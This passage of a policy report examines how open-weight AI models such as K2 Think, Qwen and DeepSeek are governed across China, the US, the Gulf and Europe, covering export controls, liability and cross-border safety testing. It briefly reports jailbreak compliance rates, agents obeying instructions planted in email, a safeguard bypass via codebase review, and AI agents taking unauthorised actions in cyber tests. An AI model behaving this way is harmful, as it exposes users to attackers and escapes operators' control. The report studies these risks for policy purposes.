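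An acceptable-use policy could extend a safety norm to users in other countries, since every user accepts the policy along with the model, but it is as hard to enforce abroad as any other licence term.

### K2 Think, from Hangzhou to Europe

In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, confirms press reports that the team built it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The team chose Qwen2.5-32B because it had not yet been trained to reason, which made it a clean test of their own methods, and because its size suited both researchers and consumer hardware.

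Alibaba released the base model Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024 under the Apache 2.0 license, which disclaims liability. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they didn't require a test before Alibaba published the weights abroad. The Chinese government could have stopped the release that month but can't now, and its draft export rules exempt technology that is already public.

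Researchers at MBZUAI first trained the model on a public collection of worked solutions from AM-Thinking-v1, which was itself built on Qwen2.5-32B by a team at the Chinese property company Beike. They then trained it further on nearly 92,000 problems with answers that a computer can check. No known Emirati rule required them to test the result for safety, but they did, and they published the scores, including the bad ones.

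K2 Think averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. It did very well at refusing openly harmful questions on four of seven test sets, but scored only 0.47 on declining to help with cyberattacks and 0.37 on one kind of disguised request. Each test set contributed 100 cases, so small differences mean little.

These tests measure how often the model refuses, which matters for people who use it through MBZUAI's website. Cheng and colleagues report no test of how much K2 Think could help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack once someone has removed the refusals. G42's safety framework has thresholds for both, but it covers G42's own models. The researchers also said they were fixing the weaknesses in the "public facing deployment", which does not change downloaded copies.

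Cerebras, a Californian company, runs the public version of the model on its own chips. No US law makes Cerebras test a customer's model. It could end the service, and Washington could press it to do so or refuse export licences for its hardware. Users would lose speed more than access, because the model also runs on other hardware. Cheng and colleagues say the Cerebras system produces about 2,000 tokens a second, compared with about 200 on ordinary cloud hardware, so a long answer of 32,000 tokens would take nearly three minutes instead of 16 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 64 gigabytes, and a compressed version can run on a good gaming computer.

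When people in Europe use MBZUAI's modified version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the AI Act requires someone to be the "provider" of the general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing in the original training. Alibaba said it trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10^24 calculations. To reach the threshold, MBZUAI would have needed about 1.2 × 10^24 more, or roughly 6 trillion tokens of training. Its additional training was almost certainly far smaller.

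Alibaba is therefore probably still the provider of the model, even though researchers in Abu Dhabi have changed it. Qwen2.5-32B is below the threshold for systemic risk, so European rules do not require anyone to test it for severe dangers. Alibaba has until August 2027 to comply with the remaining duties, because it published the model before the rules took effect. MBZUAI does have duties for the chatbot on its website, such as making clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

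Liability is just as scattered. The EU's revised product liability law treats software as a product, but it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A German hospital attacked with a modified version of K2 Think could sue the attacker if the police identified them, but a claim against MBZUAI or Alibaba would be unlikely to succeed.

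The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In this case the order would go to Alibaba, in Hangzhou, but copies already in Europe would keep working. If someone in Brazil then retrained K2 Think and published the result, the same questions would arise again, with one more country involved.

A developer can shorten this chain by training its own base model. MBZUAI did so within three months with K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters. *K2-V2* (2025) shows that the model was weaker than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on a broad knowledge test (75% against 86%) but stronger on hard science questions (55% against 35%). MBZUAI is clearly the model's provider, so a regulator would at least know whom to contact.

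### The case for release and the case against

Supporters of open release care about access, scrutiny and independence. TII's Hakim Hacid made the point about access in Abu Dhabi. Outsiders can examine open weights in ways that a closed developer may not allow. Casper and Mindermann list easier safety research and less concentration of power among the benefits.

Independence became much more pressing in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models. Anthropic took both offline for all users because screening each one was too complex. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period preceded the order, so price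 and quality probably explain much of the fall.

Critics doubt that Chinese open models give their users independence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the models to Huawei's telecom business, in which customers who bought the cheap part of the system came to depend on the rest. MBZUAI's K2 Think is a counterexample, since it combined Chinese weights, from Qwen2.5, with American hardware. Sharma's point is stronger for future models, because MBZUAI already has Qwen2.5 but can't count on Chinese companies to publish its successors.

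The argument against open release is that it allows misuse nobody can reverse. According to Casper and Mindermann, powerful open models already play a part in many misuse incidents. They single out tools that create fake nude images, and say safeguards against these need to keep working after a model is modified. Concerns about weapons and cyberattacks are mostly about the next few years, and are more urgent because open models are not far behind closed ones.

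People disagree within each region as much as between regions:

- **Gulf.** TII's researchers promote open release, and the UAE's AI minister prefers to regulate outcomes. G42's own framework would stop it from publishing a dangerous model's weights.
- **China.** Xi and the WAICO agreement favor open source. Yet Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped lead the London meeting that asked for dangerous releases to wait, and officials have discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) says the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.
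- **United States.** Nvidia organised the industry letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic didn't sign, as Masnick (2026) recounts. Some officials are hostile to open weights because the best ones are Chinese, but Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that they have stopped short of asking for a full ban.
- **Europe.** Mistral is the main Western company still championing open models. The British institute measures how fast they are catching up, and EU law favors open release up to the systemic-risk threshold.

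Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to ban all open models or to allow every release. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter of open weights, says that the letter has more than 230 signatories and that the disagreement is about when the risks justify a restriction and whether restrictions would mainly help the largest laboratories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that his company never sought a ban. According to SiliconANGLE, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

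Masnick thinks this amounts to a ban on everything that makes open models good, and he has a point about the most capable ones. A fair test of an open model has to assume that an attacker has removed its safeguards, so the model can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability altogether. A closed model with the same ability can pass because of its filters and monitoring. If strong programming and strong hacking go together, the same rule will allow closed frontier models and block open ones. Amodei's supporters can reply that the two kinds of release do differ in risk, and that a test that ignored the difference would be useless. Both sides are right, so "equal treatment" doesn't settle the dispute.

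The letter answers that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Closed developers can also give defenders early access, so the case for open weights is much weaker for a bank in New York than for a hospital in Muscat. An American company might not offer the hospital access, and could withdraw it overnight if it did.

*Beyond the Binary* and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* propose a middle course, in which the conditions of release depend on the model's risk. Transformer's version might eventually limit the riskiest weights to verified users with approved purposes. Meta tried something like this in February 2023, when it offered the first Llama model only to researchers who applied, but someone posted the weights online about a week later. Verified access can work as long as nobody leaks the weights, which is hard to ensure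 across hundreds of laboratories in dozens of countries.

### Whether a ban could work

A government could ban publishing dangerous weights, hosting them, or using them. The three are very different to enforce.

An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the US government's AI risk review should cover open-weight models, with a ban on those that fail. A ban on hosting them would be fairly practical, because most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face and run large models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies have to obey American law. Criminals would still find copies, as they do with pirated films and child abuse images, but laws against that material still make it harder to find.

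A ban on hosting a model works better for large models than small ones, because most people would have to rent hardware to run a large one, and cloud companies could refuse. Nobody could enforce it for K2 Think on a home computer. Even for large models, an American ban would not reach ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing weights, or data centres in China. It would probably reach Gulf data centres run by American companies, which the UAE might see as a repeat of the 2023 chip restrictions.

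The law may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing scheme should include speech protections in case they do. A Brookings commentary compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and predicts that a ban would reduce innovation and provoke retaliation from other countries.

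The more serious problem for safety is that a country acting alone would ban the wrong models. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, it would remove the weaker open models and leave the strongest, which are Chinese. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) also examines what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A Gulf government would lose its best alternative to closed American models, while its adversaries would keep the models they had already downloaded.

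Export controls have a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can work only at the right chokepoints. Just Security argues more broadly that controls can delay a rival but can't determine who leads when developers on every continent adapt and share models.

The best point to control open-weight models is before publication, at the few companies able to train a near-frontier model. A narrow agreement looks feasible, under which the United States and China would each require these companies to run a worst-case test for automated hacking and biological weapons, and to delay releasing any model that fails until defenders have had time to prepare. The rule would also cover later Gulf models built on those weights, since MBZUAI or HUMAIN can't adapt a model before it is published. It would not apply to smaller and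 older models.

Beijing has a motive to restrict open models, because criminals could use a Chinese model against Chinese networks as easily as against American ones. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania expects that if models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are considered risky, China won't want them to be open either. China's draft export list already includes malicious code generation as something to keep inside the country, and companies already register their releases. To restrict risky models, officials would have to add a test to the registration and be willing to refuse companies whose free models have won China many users abroad.

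The UAE would eventually need to join too. K2-V2 suggests that Emirati researchers can train a competitive base model themselves, and the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi will give them far more computing power.

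## Export controls, sanctions and the dispute over copying models

The chips in Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus will be American, so officials in Washington can decide who uses them and on what terms. The terms they have published since 2023 are about China, mainly who owns a data centre and who rents time on it, and do not cover what a model trained there can do.

Export controls and sanctions mostly classify companies and people by nationality, whereas a release rule for dangerous models has to classify the models by what they can do. This difference makes talks on open models awkward, because a Chinese official who has dealt with American export controls for years has some reason to suspect that a release rule is another export control.

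| Instrument | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Effect on weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip licences | Advanced chips and servers | Exporters and the data centres they supply | None |
| US rule of November 2026 | Computing power for Chinese companies | Exporters and data-centre operators in any country | None |
| US directive of June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two closed models | Anthropic | None |
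| US procurement bans | Official use of certain Chinese AI | Government bodies | Stops official use only |
| US Entity List | Goods, software and unpublished technology for listed organisations | Anyone who exports to them | None |
| Chinese registration and draft controls | Transfers of AI technology abroad | Chinese developers | None |

### Chips for the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, which determine which goods need an export licence. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to group D:4, a list it had drawn up over worries about missile technology and that included all six Gulf states. Exporters could still apply for licences, but ECFR reports that flagship Gulf projects stopped or fell behind.

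G42 responded by cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both sets of partners. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

The divestment covered equipment and shares but not model weights. G42 and MBZUAI still built K2 Think on an Alibaba model in 2025, and there is no public sign that American officials objected.

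President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 led to an AI agreement under which the UAE may buy up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. BIS issued the first licences that October, for Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars, according to The Express Tribune's *US allows Nvidia to resume some chip sales to UAE, report says* (2025). None of those chips were for G42. American companies would run them in their own data centres in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

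In November, when the Saudi crown prince visited the White House, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each to G42 and HUMAIN. HUMAIN's 35,000 would be about 6% of the 600,000 chips it has said it will buy.

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 and into A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment. Some newspapers took this to mean that the UAE no longer needed licences for AI chips, a mistake that National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects. The rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement and exempts only approved recipients:

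- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. After that they have to apply again unless they have become American companies.
- Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on the list.

TII and MBZUAI, which publish the UAE's open models, aren't named either. They can import chips without a licence only if BIS counts them as government agencies. The other five Gulf states remain in D:4, so Saudi Arabia still needs a licence for each purchase.

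BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's own export controls and its military ties to the United States, including its help in a recent American operation against Iran. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, and critics saw another motive for the change. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify.

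BIS did not use its greatest leverage in the Gulf to ask for anything on AI safety. The rule has no condition about testing models or releasing weights. BIS could, for example, have asked TII to publish the safety framework that TII promised at Seoul.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to close that gap on 19 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company with headquarters in China. A data centre operator that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. Operators must check their customers' direct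 and indirect owners.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take nearly four months to train Kimi K2, a leading open model of 2025. A Chinese start-up can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and modest training runs. It can't avoid the limit by splitting a large order between networked sites, because linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

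BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, so a Gulf data centre can continue to run the software that recommends videos on a Chinese app.

The July exemptions probably don't protect Gulf operators from this rule. BIS warned in July that its approvals do not override the licence requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, where it has now put the new control. If so, G42 can receive B200 chips without a licence but needs one before it rents more than about 330 of them to Alibaba. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also says it may downgrade the status of countries that tolerate evasion, a risk for the UAE, which had held its new status for four months.

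HUMAIN can still run humain-m3, its Arabic model built on MiniMax's weights, for Saudi customers on American chips, because the computing power is for HUMAIN and not for MiniMax. If the two companies trained a successor together in Riyadh, the work might count as computing "for" MiniMax. The course with the least legal risk is to download a finished Chinese model and have little contact with its developer. This is bad for safety, because the developer knows the model best and HUMAIN would benefit from its help.

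*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself, with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a case. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also takes part in the AI talks with China. Those talks leave out chip controls, but Chinese negotiators are unlikely to forget that his department helped write the rule.

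### The order that shut off two American models

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on the afternoon of 12 June 2026. It barred access by all foreigners, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way round the model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

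The government has not published the order, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic played down the danger. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one against all foreigners everywhere.

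The United States once had a more predictable instrument, an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The control excluded open weights because American export law generally exempts published technology. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and formally repealed it, including the control on weights, in the November 2026 rule.

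Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI.

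The episode hardened both positions on open weights, because it showed how quickly a government can withdraw a closed model. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear technical grounds. The order lacked such grounds, so it was no use as a precedent, because other governments could not tell what model behavior would justify a similar order.

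### A ban on Chinese models that has not happened

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had been looking for ways to do so since 2025. They had considered sanctions, security warnings and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

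Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff spent weeks considering options that included a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban, although it would have removed some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors.

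Experts interviewed by China's state-run Global Times called the reported US push to ban Chinese AI models a sign of anxiety about losing a technological monopoly and said restrictions would not halt Chinese progress (Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

Some narrower bans exist. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and that December Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Officials have good reasons to keep state secrets away from a foreign company's app, but these bans do less for safety because they bind only officials, and an American criminal can still download the model.

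The latest proposal, which officials were considering in November 2026, is a milder requirement that American companies say on their websites when they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim is to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It is unclear whether the plan has much support, or whether humain-m3, a Saudi model with a Chinese foundation, would count as Chinese. Disclosing a model's origin would not tell customers whether anyone had tested it.

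### The distillation dispute

Companies routinely distil their own models, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers to make a cheaper version. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's closed model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of exploiting American models (O'Brien (2026), *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). His office promised to share more information with developers, help them detect the practice, and work out with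 industry how to hold offenders responsible (Bloomberg Government (2026), *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*).

Chinese officials rejected the accusation as baseless. Their defenders add that American developers trained their own models on other people's books and articles, often without permission, and are badly placed to complain about copying.

Distillation raises a safety concern because a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the refusals and monitoring that surround the original. But the figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders can't check them.

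Chinese developers can't have built their models mainly out of Claude's answers. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2. The developers could still have gained a good deal, because a fairly small number of well-reasoned examples late in training can improve a model's reasoning considerably.

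The American response has been mostly technical so far. In October 2026 Anthropic reported further large-scale attempts to copy its models and stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by 15 October the government had not put any developer of Chinese open models on the Entity List over distillation. A month later officials were still looking for measures that would not provoke Beijing, so a listing did not seem close.

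If BIS added MiniMax to the Entity List, the effect on the Gulf would be indirect. HUMAIN already has MiniMax's weights, and the list restricts what people send to a listed company, not what they download from it. But HUMAIN's American suppliers might worry about a customer that works with a listed company.

Distillation has already made cooperation on safety a little harder. Developers who fear copying hide their models' reasoning and screen users more closely, so independent safety researchers lose access too. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, which would include a Chinese subsidiary in Dubai.

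### Listed institutes and absent researchers

BIS has put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List for other reasons, and two of them were among the main Chinese partners of foreign groups working on AI safety. It listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, saying that the company's research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu's safety framework under the Seoul commitments was due less than four weeks later, and the company missed the deadline. There is no evidence that the listing was the reason, though it is unlikely to have encouraged Zhipu to comply.

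In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, to its Entity List, accusing it of developing large AI models for defence purposes. A year earlier the academy had helped host the IDAIS meeting that produced the Beijing red lines. Both organisations said the decisions had no factual basis. BIS gives its reasons in a sentence or two and keeps the evidence secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it was right.

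Neither listing stopped open releases. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is among the strongest open models of 2026.

People may still talk to a listed organisation and share published research with it. The restrictions apply to unpublished technical information, which can include a method for testing whether a model helps to make a pathogen. An American laboratory that wanted to show Zhipu such a method would have to ask its lawyers first, and many would advise against it. BIS could make an exception for safety testing, as it did for work on technical standards. After it listed Huawei in 2019, American engineers began to withdraw from standards groups where Huawei was present, so BIS made the standards exception in 2020 and widened it in 2022.

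The caution spread to academic conferences in March 2026, when NeurIPS published submission rules that excluded institutions under US sanctions and linked to a search tool that included the Entity List. NeurIPS is the leading machine-learning conference and the main place where Chinese scientists meet Western colleagues. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and a national science association said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. Within days the organisers apologised for the rule, which resulted from a misunderstanding with their lawyers. They explained that the tool covered far more than the law required and limited the rule to a much shorter list of sanctioned parties.

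Visas are a steadier obstacle. A 2020 presidential proclamation keeps out many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military research. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, but by August President Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. None of the five IDAIS meetings has taken place in the United States.

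Chinese authorities limit travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that the travellers would give away secrets. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the Paris summit that February. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had stopped two founders of Manus, a start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving China. The government blocked the purchase the next month.

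A meeting in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would avoid the American visa problem, but Chinese travel restrictions would still apply, and Americans have to observe the Entity List wherever they are.

### Export controls that end at publication

Beijing is moving in the same direction as Washington, with registration of open releases and draft controls on 23 AI technologies. Chinese officials had been considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs since at least July 2026, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026).

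Like the Chinese draft, American law exempts published technology. A safety agreement would have to close this gap in both countries and treat worldwide publication as the riskiest kind of export.

### Whether controls buy time or lose customers

Supporters of chip controls argue that they slow Chinese developers down and give everyone else time to prepare. Some of the best evidence that the controls slow developers comes from the developers themselves. In a 2024 interview Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. Chip controls are also among the few controls that can work on open models, because a developer needs chips to train a model before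 it can publish the weights.

The main evidence against the controls' effectiveness is Kimi K3. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes how, after almost four years of American chip controls, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released this 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how much sooner Moonshot would have released such a model without them. American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on selling some advanced chips directly to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

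A delay also does little good unless someone uses the time. Six months could let hospitals and banks patch their software, but no American chip rule requires anyone to do so.

The opposing argument is that controls drive customers to China. ECFR's account of the Gulf after 2023 supports it, since Chinese firms moved in with AI platforms when American chips became scarce. The Gulf's more recent use of Chinese models is weaker evidence than it looks, because MBZUAI built K2 Think on Qwen after the UAE had its chip agreement, and HUMAIN built humain-m3 on a MiniMax model after Washington had approved the company's first chips. Airbnb also uses Qwen, though it has never had trouble getting American models. Bresnick, an analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026), attributes the choice of Chinese models mainly to cost and the freedom to adapt a downloaded model. He thinks unpredictable American policy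 makes things worse but does not consider it the main cause.

The two arguments are about different measures, so they conflict less than their supporters suppose. Limiting Chinese developers' computing power can slow the next open model without affecting anyone in the Gulf. Cutting off customers in friendly countries, as Washington did with chips in 2023 and with Fable 5 in 2026, does nothing to slow Chinese developers and gives those customers a reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup. The November rule mostly limits Chinese developers' computing power, although it also puts Gulf operators at risk of losing chips for what their tenants do.

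Under Just Security's proposal, the US government would apply the same tests to every advanced model, American or Chinese, and allow only those that pass into the American market. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of human control. Beijing would find such a rule easier to accept than a ban, and a Gulf government could copy it without choosing a side. Open-weight models would have to be tested before publication, so Zhipu would have to give an unpublished model to testers whom Americans trust. If the model failed, the testers might need an export licence to explain the reason to Zhipu.

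## Testing models and reporting incidents across borders

No testing body has the trust of both Washington and Beijing, and a shared rule about dangerous models would be hard to keep without one. Suppose the two governments agreed to stop their companies from releasing any model that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. When a model passed its test in one country, officials in the other would have to guess how hard the testers had tried. Holding a model back costs a company sales, so a government that suspected the other of lax testing would soon come under pressure to relax its own.

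### Why each side doubts the other's tests

Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong (2026) describes the distrust between Chinese and American officials in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Chinese officials can't separate the evaluation system from the interests of the American companies whose closed models it developed around, while American officials see Chinese safety pledges that nobody outside China has verified.

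Dong also argues that American terms such as "safety case" have become tools of industrial policy, used to shield chosen companies and make export controls look respectable. One of Dong's own examples fits this argument badly. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, causing no known harm. Testers who wanted to protect American companies would be unlikely to have published this.

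The US government's arrangements give Chinese officials better grounds for doubt. CAISI, the American testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a separate, voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not specify whether CAISI's tests will be part of the scheme. By early September the government had not published its criteria for these reviews, according to Chen (2026) in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, so Chinese officials can't look up what an American model has to pass.

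Dong proposes building the means of checking first and letting trust follow, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they used satellites and seismic monitors to check arms agreements. Third parties would run tests that anyone could repeat. Cryptographic records would show which model ran and what it did, without revealing its weights. This order is sensible, but much of the technology is immature, and someone would still have to decide where to set the red lines.

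### The network of safety institutes

Allied governments have gone furthest in testing models together. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor any Gulf state belonged. The membership was the same in December 2025, when the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

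Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which governments state common views and then act separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. They class the Seoul ministerial statement as coordination, and the American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 as collaboration. By that standard the network has produced some real collaboration:

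- **November 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the pilot used testing software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.
- **Early 2025.** Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, to see whether the models' refusals held up outside English. They were often somewhat weaker. Automatic graders also made mistakes, so people who spoke the languages had to check the results.
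- **July 2025.** Members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private data and cyberattack skills.

All the models in the first two exercises were open-weight, which made joint work simpler because each institute could run its own copy. The ten languages included Farsi, Malay and Telugu but not Arabic, which a Gulf member could have covered.

Such exercises can help governments understand why two competent teams get different scores from the same model. Small choices, such as how many attempts the model gets, can change the result. The United States and China have no equivalent exercise, so if their testers disagreed about a model, neither side would know whether the cause was bad faith or a difference in test settings.

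### What CAISI found in DeepSeek and Kimi

The US government tests Chinese models without Chinese help. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

In CAISI's tests, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also calculated that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

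The security results were worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

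Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, so the evaluation had a political purpose from the start. Eric Hartford, an American developer who publishes modified open models, accused the government of demonising DeepSeek and correctly pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft.

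The jailbreak figure matters for a company that offers DeepSeek to the public. It is less useful for judging the risk from determined criminals, who can train the refusals out of any open model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The figure for planted instructions is more worrying, because the victim is the person using the model. If a ministry in Muscat let a DeepSeek agent read its email, an outsider could send a message with hidden instructions and the agent might follow them. The cost comparison is the weakest of the three, since the price of running an open model depends on who hosts it.

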